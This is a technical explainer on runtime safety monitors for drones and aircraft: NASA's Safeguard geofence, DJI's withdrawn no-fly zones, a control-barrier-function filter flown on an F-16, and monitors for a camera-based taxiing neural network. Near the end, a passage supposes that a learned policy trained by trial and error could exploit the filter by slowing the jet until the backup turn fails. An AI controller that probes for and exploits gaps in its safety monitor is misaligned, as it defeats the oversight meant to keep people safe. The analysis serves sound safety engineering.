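The hard boundary is the limit the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε inside it (or outside it, for a stay-out region), where ε is the farthest the drone could travel once flight termination begins. The warning boundary lies farther back, at a distance ρε from the hard boundary, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

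If termination means cutting the power, then without drag, wind or delay, a drone at height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to reach the ground, where g is 9.81 m/s². It keeps its horizontal speed v as it falls, so ε = v√(2h/g). A fall from 30 m lasts about 2.5 seconds. The table gives the resulting distances from the hard boundary, with ρ set to 1.5 as an example.

| Speed at 30 m altitude | Terminate boundary (ε) | Warning boundary (1.5ε) |
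|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 5 m | 7 m |
| 5 m/s | 12 m | 19 m |
| 8 m/s | 20 m | 30 m |

ε depends on height as well as speed. A drone falling from 120 m, close to the usual US ceiling of 400 feet for small drones, takes about five seconds to reach the ground, so ε at 8 m/s doubles to 40 m.

Because ε depends on speed, the terminate boundary moves towards the hard boundary as the drone slows down. A drone that gets its warning at 8 m/s, 30 m from the hard boundary, and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 16 m to stop. It stops about 14 m from the hard boundary without reaching the terminate boundary. Safeguard therefore gives the autopilot a fair chance to stop the drone, and cuts the power only if the autopilot does not respond in time.

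The real calculation is more cautious. In the version Geuther and colleagues describe, the software assumes that the drone accelerates towards the fence for another 0.55 seconds before it falls. At 2 m/s², this adds 1.1 m/s to the drone's speed and nearly 3 m to the horizontal distance it covers while falling from 30 m. The software then adds allowances for GPS error, for smoothing the polygon's corners and for anything else the operator wants to cover.

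### What wind does to the buffer

Wind carries a falling drone beyond the point the simple formula predicts. The formula gives an ε of zero for a hovering drone, but the drone could still drift across a fence as it falls. Geuther and colleagues measured the effect by cutting the power to two drones in flight while preparing for a NASA competition.

The first test was more informative than planned because Safeguard had to contain an unscripted fault. The drone, a Tarot X6, was supposed to fly a search pattern and then head for the south-western edge of its area. When the operator switched it to automatic flight, it surged upwards. Its autopilot then began an emergency descent without holding position, and an 8-knot wind pushed the drone west towards a different part of the fence. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control, and the drone came down inside the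 boundary.

The Tarot fell from about 39 m and travelled roughly 6 m farther than the simple formula predicts. The second drone, a DJI S1000, flew as planned. It fell from 28.5 m with a 6-knot wind roughly behind it and travelled about 15 m, roughly 3 m farther than predicted. After scaling both falls to a height of 30 m, Geuther and colleagues estimate that each knot of wind adds 0.57 m to the distance travelled.

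The competition's wind limit was 15 knots, which by this estimate adds 8.6 m to the buffer. A drone flying at 5 m/s at a height of 30 m needs a buffer of about 12 m in still air, so the wind brings the total to 21 m. The team added a fixed 10 m for wind. In a simulation that varied the drag by 20% and the wind by 2 knots, the drone travelled at most 22.5 m horizontally as it fell, which just about supports the 10 m allowance.

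Two falls are weak evidence for a general rule. The estimate attributes all the extra distance to wind, although drag and the last lift from the slowing propellers also affected it. The tests showed how easily an operator can choose the wrong settings. The Tarot flew with an acceleration setting of 2 m/s² but would have needed 4 m/s² to match its actual fall. That part of the prediction was about 3 m short, though the other allowances covered the difference. The team raised the setting to 4 m/s² for the S1000, when 2 m/s² would have been enough.

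Young and colleagues suggest assuming the worst wind in the forecast and forbidding take-off when the wind exceeds a threshold. As with the robot whose designers always assume a wet floor, the drone loses usable space on calm days. A gentler backup, such as a parachute, would let the wind carry the drone further. If the parachute slowed the descent to 5 m/s, a drone at 30 m would take six seconds to land, and a 15-knot wind could carry it more than 40 m.

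### The flight tests

In the first series of flights that Young and colleagues report, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the boundary of a rectangular stay-in region at NASA's Langley Research Center. Safeguard was on board but not connected to the controls, so the team could compare its signals with the drone's recorded position on both sides of the boundary. They found no false alarms and no missed detections. They do not give the number of crossings, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the error rate from this result.

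The wires were connected for the second series. The drone flew along a street at 8 m/s and a height of 30 m, on a route planned to enter a stay-out zone over a road junction. At the warning boundary it "bounced", meaning it stopped and backed away. The autopilot then tried to continue along the route, and the drone bounced twice more. It flew more slowly on these attempts, so it got closer to the zone before each warning, as the formula for ε implies.

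The team then made the autopilot ignore all commands, including the warning. The drone kept going until it reached the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered an automatic landing and kept it out of the zone. Many of the tests used a landing instead of a fall to avoid destroying the drone. They show that the signal came in time, but a powered landing is a milder test of ε, which is meant to cover a fall.

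Geuther and colleagues ran that missing test by cutting the power twice. They had first rehearsed eight times, with the termination signal lighting a lamp or cutting a dummy wire. The two power cuts were part of a campaign of 48 flights lasting four hours in total. By comparison, the Auto GCAS team flew more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. The Safeguard tests show that the complete chain works, from the position reading to the cut cable, but there were too few to reveal much about how often it would fail over thousands of flights.

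### What NASA proved and what it estimated

NASA's formal proofs concern geometry, specifically whether a given point lies inside a given polygon. They do not establish that the drone is at that point, that the polygon matches the ground, or that the drone will fall no farther than ε.

Even the geometric proof has gaps. Dill and colleagues specified Safeguard's main functions in the proof checker PVS and proved many of the core sub-functions correct, including one that checks whether a ray crosses a particular edge. Proving the whole ray-casting method correct is much harder and probably requires the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The work still uncovered awkward polygon shapes that the programmers then had to handle.

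The proofs also assume exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds. Rounding matters most where a program chooses between two branches, because a tiny error can send it down the wrong one. In ray casting, for example, a ray that passes almost exactly through a corner may be counted as crossing one edge too many, and the program then gives the wrong answer even if the drone is far from the fence. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in NASA's winding-number code in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*. They proposed an automatic rewrite of the program and proved it correct in PVS. Suppose the original program tests whether a quantity is at most zero, and rounding could change the quantity by up to e. The new program accepts "yes" only if the computed value is at most −e, and "no" only if it is above e. Otherwise, it issues a warning. A geofence can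 treat that warning as a violation, though this occasionally causes a needless alarm.

Safeguard's developers dealt with rounding by testing. Dill and colleagues compared the code with its specification on 500 polygons, with 200 points each, and checked that the two disagreed only at points very close to an edge. An earlier test by Dill, Young and Hayhurst classified a million random points against four regions without an error. These results are strong evidence that the geometry is correct, but not a complete proof.

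The other inputs are estimates, and an error in any of them can let a drone cross the geofence even if the geometry code is correct.

Safeguard uses a few parameters for each type of drone to estimate how far it will fall, and Young and colleagues wanted to test these parameters on a broader range of aircraft. Some fixed-wing drones can glide a long way without power, so flight termination has to force their control surfaces into positions that bring them down quickly.

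A geofencing system must track the drone's position, but GPS signals weaken under trees, reflect off buildings, and can be jammed or spoofed, meaning that an attacker broadcasts false signals. Comparing two GPS sources reveals a fault in one, but not a false signal that affects both in the same way. NASA therefore also tested Locata, a positioning system that uses ground transmitters. It is independent of GPS but works only where someone has installed the transmitters.

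Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, show how the quality of the position data affects the buffer for a drone that brakes instead of falling. If the drone approaches the fence at speed c, gets a position update every Δ seconds, has a typical position error of σ and can brake at rate a, the warning must come no later than at a distance of

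cΔ + 2σ + c²/(2a).

The last term is the stopping distance from the robot example. With c at 8 m/s, updates every 0.2 seconds, a typical position error (σ) of 2 m and braking at 4 m/s², the three terms are 1.6, 4 and 8 m. The first two, which come from imperfect sensing, make up about two-fifths of the total. Position errors can also exceed 2σ. If they follow a bell curve, about one reading in 44 is off by more than that in the dangerous direction, so the guarantee is only probabilistic, as it is for any monitor with an imperfect view of the system. Balachandran and colleagues' PVS proof covers only the case in which the update interval and the position error are negligible.

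In the prototype, the operator loads the boundary polygons before the flight. Dill and colleagues apply the standards that airlines use for navigation data, which require evidence that the data are accurate, complete, up to date, traceable to their origin and uncorrupted. These checks can catch a damaged file or an old map, but they help less if the operator draws the wrong area or a crowd gathers in a field that was empty when surveyed.

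### Giving the drone a way round

Safeguard can keep a drone out of a zone, but it cannot choose a new course so that the drone can complete its mission. In the street test, the drone would have kept bouncing for as long as its route led through the junction. NASA therefore paired Safeguard with ICAROUS, software that plans manoeuvres and sends them to the autopilot. Some of ICAROUS's core algorithms also have formal proofs. Dill, Young and Hayhurst regard the two systems as complementary because ICAROUS can change the drone's course while Safeguard monitors it independently.

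Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, report 123 flights between June 2017 and March 2018, not all of which used both Safeguard and ICAROUS. ICAROUS made the drone bounce off the geofence or land when Safeguard signalled, and on other flights it steered round the stay-out zone and rejoined the planned route. In one test, the team deliberately placed a waypoint outside the stay-in region. The drone bounced off the geofence several times before the software dropped that waypoint and sent the drone to the next.

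The team observed no false alarms or missed detections from Safeguard, even though GPS reception was patchy in places, but they had only looked over the flight data and had not yet analysed them in detail. In these tests the landing depended on the autopilot, because ICAROUS responded to the termination signal by commanding the autopilot to land. An autopilot that had stopped responding to commands might not have landed the drone, which is why Safeguard's design has a separate route to the motors.

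*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes a larger programme with the same dependence. Safeguard flew alongside monitors for the battery, the radio link, satellite navigation, nearby obstacles and the risk to people below. On 61 flights from August 2021 to July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. On 54 more, up to October 2023, it sent commands to the autopilot. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, trusted controller in case the autopilot failed.

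Several monitors can trigger different responses, so the designers ranked landing at once first, flying to an assigned landing site second, and hovering third. On one flight, the drone was between two virtual buildings and over a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle monitor's response was to hover, and the risk monitor's was to land immediately. Because landing ranked higher, the drone began to descend, and the pilot took over within seconds. The test confirmed that the ranking worked as programmed, but it did not show whether descending there would have been the safest choice. Ancel and colleagues say that virtual hazards did not allow full validation.

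### DJI's geofence and its withdrawal

DJI's system worked on a much larger scale but with much weaker assurance. Fortune (2015) reports that it compared the drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app and stopped the drone from entering restricted airspace. DJI dates its first geofencing to 2013. The version launched in late 2015 let users authorise themselves to fly in some zones. For the strictest zones, they had to apply to DJI and wait for staff to approve an unlocking licence.

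On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its US map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones". The app still alerts the pilot, but the drone no longer stops. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, the change covers places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. DJI had started making the same change in the United Kingdom and several EU countries a year earlier.

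DJI gives three main reasons for withdrawing its no-fly zones. First, aviation regulators hold the operator responsible, and in more than a decade they had not required geofencing. They had chosen other measures, such as Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast an identifying code like a number plate. Second, the fence delayed legitimate flights. A pilot could get the FAA's automated approval immediately and still have to wait for DJI, which was a particular problem for emergency services. Third, DJI had drawn its airport zones from an international template that did not always match the FAA's map.

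The second and third reasons describe real failures of the fence, which blocked people who had permission and sometimes had the wrong boundaries. DJI could have fixed both with better data and faster unlocking, without removing the block. The decision to remove it rests on the first reason, which concerns who should be responsible for a flight.

Critics objected that drones could now fly into places where an intrusion is dangerous. EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes “Geo-Fencing” From DJI Drones In The U.S* presents the change as an added problem for the United States and attributes it to Beijing. DJI denies any political motive, and the earlier changes in Europe support its account. The safety objection is stronger. DJI calls the system "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", but it also says the fence was meant to keep pilots from entering restricted airspace unintentionally. Those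 pilots are the most likely to miss or misunderstand a warning, and a fence that blocks the drone protects them even if they do.

There is little evidence of how much the fence achieved. DJI reports no sign of increased risk in Europe since the change, but gives no incident figures and no count of the flights the fence used to stop. In 2017, when the fence was in force, Young and colleagues noted that the FAA was receiving over 100 reports of inappropriate drone flights a month, a number that had risen dramatically in two years. The fence could still have been useful, because the number of drones was growing and DJI did not make all of them.

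The best-known incident is no more conclusive. In January 2025 a DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles fires. The authorities were still looking for its operator when DJI announced the change, so removing the no-fly zones cannot have caused the collision. The collision also doesn't show whether the old geofence failed. A geofence can stop a drone at a wildfire only if someone has drawn a temporary zone around the fire and the drone has received it, and it isn't known whether this drone had the zone in its map or whether its operator had unlocked it. A single collision is also too little data to estimate how often collisions happened before or after the change.

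### Who may move the boundary

Safeguard protects against a faulty autopilot. Its polygons stay fixed during the flight and the autopilot cannot edit them, nor could a learned policy in its place. But the operator loads the polygons, so an operator who wants to fly over a prison can leave it off the map. DJI's fence was aimed at the operator. The company drew the zones and decided who could unlock the strictest ones, which gave it some control over careless pilots. The fence offered little protection against a fault in the drone itself, because it depended on the drone's own GPS.

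Because DJI controlled the boundary, it could also remove it easily. It didn't need to change the hardware or get a regulator's consent. It published new data, and users connected the app to the internet and tapped "Update". A company that can correct a wrong zone on all its drones this way can also remove every zone, and proving the geometry code correct would not have prevented that.

One remedy is to separate the two roles so that neither the operator nor the manufacturer sets the limits alone. Dill, Young and Hayhurst envisage a service provider that supplies no-fly zones to Safeguard before each flight, much as airline crews already receive official notices. They also suggest that airspace rules, rather than the operator, could determine what happens when a drone ignores a warning. This arrangement would still need a quick way to admit police and fire drones that have permission to enter,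 since delays in admitting them were one of DJI's reasons for withdrawing its no-fly zones.

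## A geofence that blends commands, flown on an F-16

NASA's Safeguard leaves a drone's commands alone until the drone reaches a boundary, then cuts the power. A jet with people on board needs a gentler method. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes Guardrails, a safety filter that Singletary, Cohen, Molnar and Ames built. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of an escape manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In September 2024, pilots flew it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that also carries its older safety trips, and tried to break the limits. As far as the team knows, this was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

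### Measuring safety with one number

The team described each limit with a safety function, h, which turns the aircraft's state into a number that is negative when the aircraft breaks the limit and zero or positive otherwise. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's altitude minus the floor's altitude. For a straight geofence, the team started with the distance to the fence and converted it into a time to collision. To enforce several limits at once, the software takes the smallest of their h values. If that value is not negative, the aircraft is within all the limits.

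A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A control barrier function is a safety function that a controller can use to get this property, by limiting how fast h may fall. In its simplest form the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With an altitude floor and an α of 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet it may descend at 10 feet per second, and at the floor it may not descend at all. Even if the pilot always descends at the maximum rate, the remaining height shrinks as e^(−0.1t), which never reaches zero. The general condition in Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, replaces αh with any function that is zero at h = 0 and rises with h.

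A typical filter of this kind solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, it finds the one closest to what the pilot or policy requested. The idea grew out of barrier functions, which engineers used to verify finished systems. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that the extended version lets them design a controller to be safe from the start.

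### Why a permitted region can be impossible to hold

The condition helps only if the aircraft can follow a command that satisfies it. Suppose a jet limited to level turns at 4 g flies at 200 m/s straight at a geofence 500 m ahead. It hasn't crossed the fence yet, so h is positive. But its turning radius is more than 1,000 m, so it will cross the fence whatever the pilot does. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it notoriously hard to verify that a chosen h avoids this problem, especially when the limits on commands are tight.

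A set of states is control invariant if some controller can keep the system inside it without exceeding the machine's limits. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set within the permitted region the "viability kernel". Computing it exactly means solving an equation over every combination of the state variables. The aircraft model in the Guardrails tests has eight state variables, so a grid with 100 points for each would contain 10^16 points.

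The backup-set method avoids this calculation. The designer supplies a small set of states that is easy to hold, such as hovering well inside a fence, and a backup controller that can hold it. In every cycle, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time T. It then takes the smaller of two numbers:

- the lowest value of h anywhere along the simulated path;
- the value, at the end of the path, of another function h_b, which is zero or positive inside the small backup set.

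The result is the implicit safety function, h_I. If h_I is zero or positive, the aircraft can fly the whole backup manoeuvre without breaking a limit and finish in a state where it can stay safe. The states that pass this test form the recoverable set for that backup. The set is control invariant, but because it depends on the chosen manoeuvre, it may be much smaller than the viability kernel.

### The escape turn and the aircraft model

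The backup manoeuvre in Guardrails is a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from the fence and holds altitude, which also avoids the floor and ceiling. In a steady level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ). The load factor, the force the pilot feels as a multiple of normal weight, is 1/cos φ. The table gives the results for 200 m/s, ignoring the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn.

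| Bank angle | Load factor | Radius | Time for 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.1 km | 64 s |
| 60° | 2.0 g | 2.4 km | 37 s |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 17 s |

The speed and the 45-degree bank come from *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), which simulates the same aircraft model. At that bank, a jet heading straight for the fence gets 4.1 km closer before the turn brings it parallel. If the jet starts 6 km away, the shortest distance to the fence on the simulated path is 1.9 km. If it starts 4.1 km away, the shortest distance is zero, so the jet starts at the edge of the recoverable set for this turn.

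The jet needs less distance to turn away if it approaches the fence at a shallow angle. At 30 degrees it needs about 550 m, and if it is flying parallel to the fence it needs none. A fixed buffer would have to be 4.1 km wide to cover the worst case, whereas a filter that simulates the turn can let the pilot fly along the fence.

The model behind the simulation tracks roll, pitch, heading, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. Its two inputs are the commanded roll rate and load factor. The team treated the aircraft as a point that always travels in the direction its nose is aimed. They neglected wind and left out the equation for changes in airspeed. They assumed that roll rate and load factor each follow their commands with a simple lag, moving towards the commanded value but never past it.

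### How the filter mixes two commands

A Simplex monitor would wait until h_I was about to fall below zero and then switch to the backup. Guardrails instead combines the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_desired + λ·u_backup

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h_I))

The desired command comes from the pilot or whatever else is flying the aircraft. When λ is 0, that command passes through unchanged, and when λ is 1, the backup has full control. The designer chooses β, which sets how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup has much influence.

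Suppose h_I is in seconds and β is 0.5 per second. The pilot rolls towards the fence at 30 degrees per second, and the backup commands the same roll rate in the opposite direction.

| h_I | λ | Blended roll command |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.007 | 30°/s towards the fence |
| 5 s | 0.08 | 25°/s towards the fence |
| 2 s | 0.37 | 8°/s towards the fence |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 6°/s away from the fence |
| 0 s | 1 | 30°/s away from the fence |

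The two commands cancel at about 1.4 seconds, where λ is 0.5. A pilot who keeps pushing toward the limit can therefore be held some way inside it by the filter's opposing command, with partial control of the aircraft. If β is 2 per second, λ is only 0.02 at 2 seconds. The pilot then has more freedom further from the limit, but the filter has to take over more abruptly.

The blend provably keeps an aircraft that starts in the recoverable set inside it. To leave, the aircraft would have to pass through a state where h_I is zero. In that state λ is 1, so the backup alone controls the aircraft and keeps it in the set. The blended command also stays within the aircraft's limits. If the pilot and the backup each command a roll rate between −90 and 90 degrees per second, any weighted average of the two is also in that range.

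Blending also takes less computation than the standard optimisation method, which has to calculate how the whole simulated path would shift if any of the eight state variables changed slightly. For this aircraft model, van Wijk and colleagues count 72 differential equations to solve in each cycle with the standard method. Blending requires only the eight that produce the path itself.

### Pilots against the filter

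The tests ran from 9 to 20 September 2024 and covered 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew all five flights. The team tested single limits first and then combined them.

In the altitude test, the floor was at 18,700 feet and the ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two limits. λ remained below 1, so the pilot never lost all control, and λ dropped quickly once the pilot steered away from a limit.

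In the geofence test, the aircraft approached the fence head-on. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded a hard roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds. λ stayed close to 1, so very little of the pilot's command reached the controls, and the aircraft held its course.

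In another test, the pilot flew toward the fence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the fence and the altitude floor at the same time. Guardrails banked the jet about 60 degrees away from the fence while pulling between 1 and 3 g to stop the descent. This tested the rule that combines limits by taking the smallest h, because one manoeuvre had to satisfy both limits.

The hardest tests added a limit on load factor. In one, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees beside the fence while the pilot spent about half a minute trying to roll it back. The pilot turned away, got control back, then rolled the other way and dived at the fence again. The jet reached the altitude floor at about the same moment. When the pilot pulled up hard, the filter allowed the climb but kept the commanded load factor at 4 g. In another test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to cross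 the fence and the floor and to exceed the load-factor limit.

The team reports success on all 14 test points. The published flight data match this for the position limits, and include several determined attempts to cross them within a single test. But 14 successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the test points had been a random sample of dangerous situations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in five.

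### The limit that the aircraft exceeded

The measured load factor went outside its permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. The team had clamped the command to this range, so the filter never commanded more than 4 g however hard the pilot pulled. This is enough in the model, where the load factor approaches its command without overshooting. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and it overshot.

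It is reasonable to call this a success as a test of pilot comfort on a jet that can turn at 9 g, but it would not be if a wing failed at 4 g. The error was in the model, so a perfect proof and bug-free code would not have prevented it. The team suggests either clamping the command a little below the true limit, or treating load factor as a state to predict and modeling the actuators better. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* gives conditions under which a disturbed system leaves its original safe set but stays within a slightly larger one. The overshoots fit that pattern, but a hard boundary requires a stronger guarantee.

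### Oscillation and early intervention

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently up and down. λ rose as the jet neared the limit, the backup pushed it away, λ fell, and the pilot's command brought it back. The team could have reduced the bobbing by making λ rise more steeply or choosing a more forceful backup manoeuvre, but did neither because they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit.

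The same weakness was worse in the simulations by van Wijk and colleagues. Their blended filter kept the aircraft inside the geofence, but λ swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked from side to side along the fence. The blending formula depends on how close the aircraft is to danger, but not on whether the pilot's current command would increase that danger. Their alternative calculates the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions at that moment. This removed the oscillation in simulation and required 24 equations per cycle, a third as many as the standard method.

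A blending filter can oscillate less than an optimising one. In a pendulum simulation by Singletary and colleagues, with aggressive settings, only the optimising filter oscillated near the boundary. Oscillation seems to depend on both the tuning and the system, so a smooth result on one machine is weak evidence about another.

Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. This is hard to avoid with the exponential formula, since λ is never exactly zero while h_I is finite. A backup turn that is gentler than necessary makes this worse by shrinking the recoverable set. In *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) tried to recover some of the lost space on drones by letting users specify better escape manoeuvres. For the F-16, the team proposes improving the turn and adjusting the blending formula. Both changes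 would need new tests, because intervening later leaves less room for errors in the model.

### A racing drone at 104 km/h

Before the F-16 flights, Singletary and colleagues used the same blending method on a racing drone. Their geofence was an invisible box, and the backup manoeuvre stopped the drone and moved it slightly away from any nearby wall. Without this retreat, the pilot could have got stuck at the edge, where the backup has nearly all the control.

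The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller. It did 400 calculations a second, each taking about 0.35 milliseconds. The team found that one setting of β could not suit both fast and slow flight, so they divided h_I by the drone's speed towards the wall. As a result, at a given value of h_I, a faster approach gives the backup more weight.

In the main test, a pilot flew at a wall of the box at up to 104 km/h. The drone began to brake 15 m from the wall, tilted to almost 90 degrees, and got no closer than 1.7 m, even though the pilot kept trying to push through. Stopping from that speed in 13.3 m takes an average deceleration of about 3.2 g. In another test, with the drone at a height of 70 m, the pilot sent no commands, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell, reached 60 km/h, and stopped 1.8 m above the ground, higher than the virtual floor at 0.5 m. On each of four other flights, the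 pilot approached a boundary two to four times, and the filter kept the drone inside every time.

These tests covered more abrupt manoeuvres than the F-16 flights and reached similar results with a different vehicle and backup. Unlike reality, the simulation had no air resistance, so the simulated drone reached 70 km/h as it fell. That error was on the safe side, since the real drone had less speed to lose.

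### What the model leaves out

Neglecting wind can make the filter underestimate the room a jet needs to turn. At 200 m/s with a 45-degree bank, a jet takes 32 seconds to turn from head-on to parallel with the fence. A wind of 15 m/s towards the fence would carry it about 480 m in that time. A jet on the edge of the recoverable set would cross the fence by roughly that distance, even if the filter worked as designed. New position readings would reveal the drift, but the backup would already be in full control and the filter would have no stronger command to give. Blending starts before the edge, which adds some margin, but the proof sets no minimum for it.

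Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of failure on a simulated spacecraft in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*. With the standard backup method, an unmodelled disturbance pushed the spacecraft past its rotation speed limit several times. Their version kept it within the limit by surrounding the predicted path with a tube containing every path that a disturbance of known maximum size could produce, and requiring the whole tube to stay safe. With their general formula, the tube widens exponentially along the path, so simulating too long a manoeuvre can shrink the usable region.

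Similar margins can cover other errors. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in the measured state, which affect both the simulation's starting point and the backup's commands. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) deals with physical quantities, such as mass or damping, that the designer knows only within a range. The software in the second paper estimates these values during operation, and the margin shrinks as the estimates improve.

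All three groups tested their methods in simulation, and each method covers only some of the possible errors. For example, the 2024 method assumes that the state is known exactly, and the method for measurement errors doesn't account for disturbances. A designer also has to know the largest error in advance. If the wind is stronger than the margin allows for, the guarantee no longer holds.

Airspeed was the other important omission. In some of the F-16 tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and the team proposes limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. A slower jet turns more tightly at the same bank angle, which helps it avoid the fence. But its wing needs a higher angle of attack to produce the same lift, and below some speed it cannot produce the 3.9 g that a level 75-degree turn needs. The filter could then rely on a turn the aircraft could not fly.

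### A learned policy in the pilot's place

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents the filter as suitable for supervising AI pilots, although only human pilots flew in the tests. The theorem supports that use because, like the proof for Simplex monitors, it assumes nothing about the primary controller's skill, training or aims. However, it places two technical conditions on that controller's commands.

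The commands must lie within the machine's permitted range, which a clamp can ensure. They must also be locally Lipschitz continuous in the state, meaning that a small change in the state may cause only a proportionately small change in the command. This ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution. Commands may still jump at particular moments in time.

Ordinary neural networks meet the smoothness condition, because their layers combine multiplication and addition with simple functions that have no jumps. A policy that picks from a short list of manoeuvres fails it, because a tiny change in its inputs can switch it from a left turn to a right turn. The theorem can still apply to such a policy if the software holds each command constant until the next update. The command then doesn't depend on the state between updates, and it jumps only at fixed times.

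Replacing the pilot with a learned policy therefore changes the mathematics very little, but the flight evidence transfers less completely. Pilots who were told to break the limits are a good substitute for a policy that flies toward the geofence. However, a policy could reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a person can move a stick, and cause actuator behaviour that the simple lag model leaves out. The load-factor overshoots came from the actuator part of the model, even with much slower human inputs.

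The pilots also turned away when a test was over, but a policy trained without the filter might keep steering toward the boundary and bob along it until the aircraft ran out of fuel.

Finally, a policy might find weaknesses that the pilots didn't look for. If it were trained by trial and error to get as close as possible to a target behind the fence, it could learn that a hard, slow turn reduces the jet's speed until the backup manoeuvre no longer works. None of the limits in the tests would forbid that turn, because none covered airspeed.

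## A neural network that steers an aircraft along the runway

In the F-16 tests, the filter's weak point was its model of how the jet moves. For an aircraft that steers by camera, the weak point is its position estimate, which can be wrong when the light changes. Boeing built a camera-based taxiing system for Assured Autonomy, a DARPA research programme. Several teams then used it to test whether monitors could keep an aircraft on the runway in conditions its neural network had not been trained on.

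A camera takes a picture of the runway, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A simple controller uses these two numbers to steer towards the centreline, and the loop repeats with a new picture. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues describe TaxiNet in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The network has 24 layers, and its developers trained and tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane.

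The controller steers using the network's position estimate, so an error in the estimate moves the aircraft. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 3 m too far left when it is actually on the centerline, the controller steers right until the estimated offset is zero, and the aircraft ends up 3 m to the right of the centerline.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) addressed failures at the design stage. They searched for conditions in which the Boeing system failed, then retrained the network. This method can make failures rarer, but it cannot show that none remain.

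### Three estimates of the same distance

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked on the runtime protection with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) lists two requirements, which are to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping unnecessarily on the runway. The second is needed because the backup manoeuvre is to stop, and a stationary aircraft blocks the runway.

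Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network.

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity readings to track sideways movement | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both of the others are unavailable |

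Adding up readings also adds up their errors. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in sideways velocity puts the position estimate out by 3 m after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in acceleration puts it out by 4.5 m after 30 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The computer-vision monitor therefore resets the GPS monitor's position from time to time, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

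A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then orders it to run normally, slow down or halt. The test is the same as for the robot and the wall, but it uses sideways distance. Suppose the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s, points 10 degrees away from the line and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 12.5 m to stop, during which it moves 2.2 m sideways. At half the speed, it moves only 0.5 m sideways. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft get closer to the edge before it has to halt. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the monitors' confidence in their own estimates to rise.

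The team synthesised the selector and the contingency manager, which means that software derived each program from a formal specification of what it must do. A proof shows that each program meets its specification. Such a proof can establish, for example, that the system always orders a halt when the predicted stopping point lies beyond the limit, but not that the estimate behind the prediction is right.

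Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they mostly can, since GPS and inertial navigation are old and well understood. The computer-vision monitor is harder to verify because it still has to find a painted line in an image.

### The demonstration

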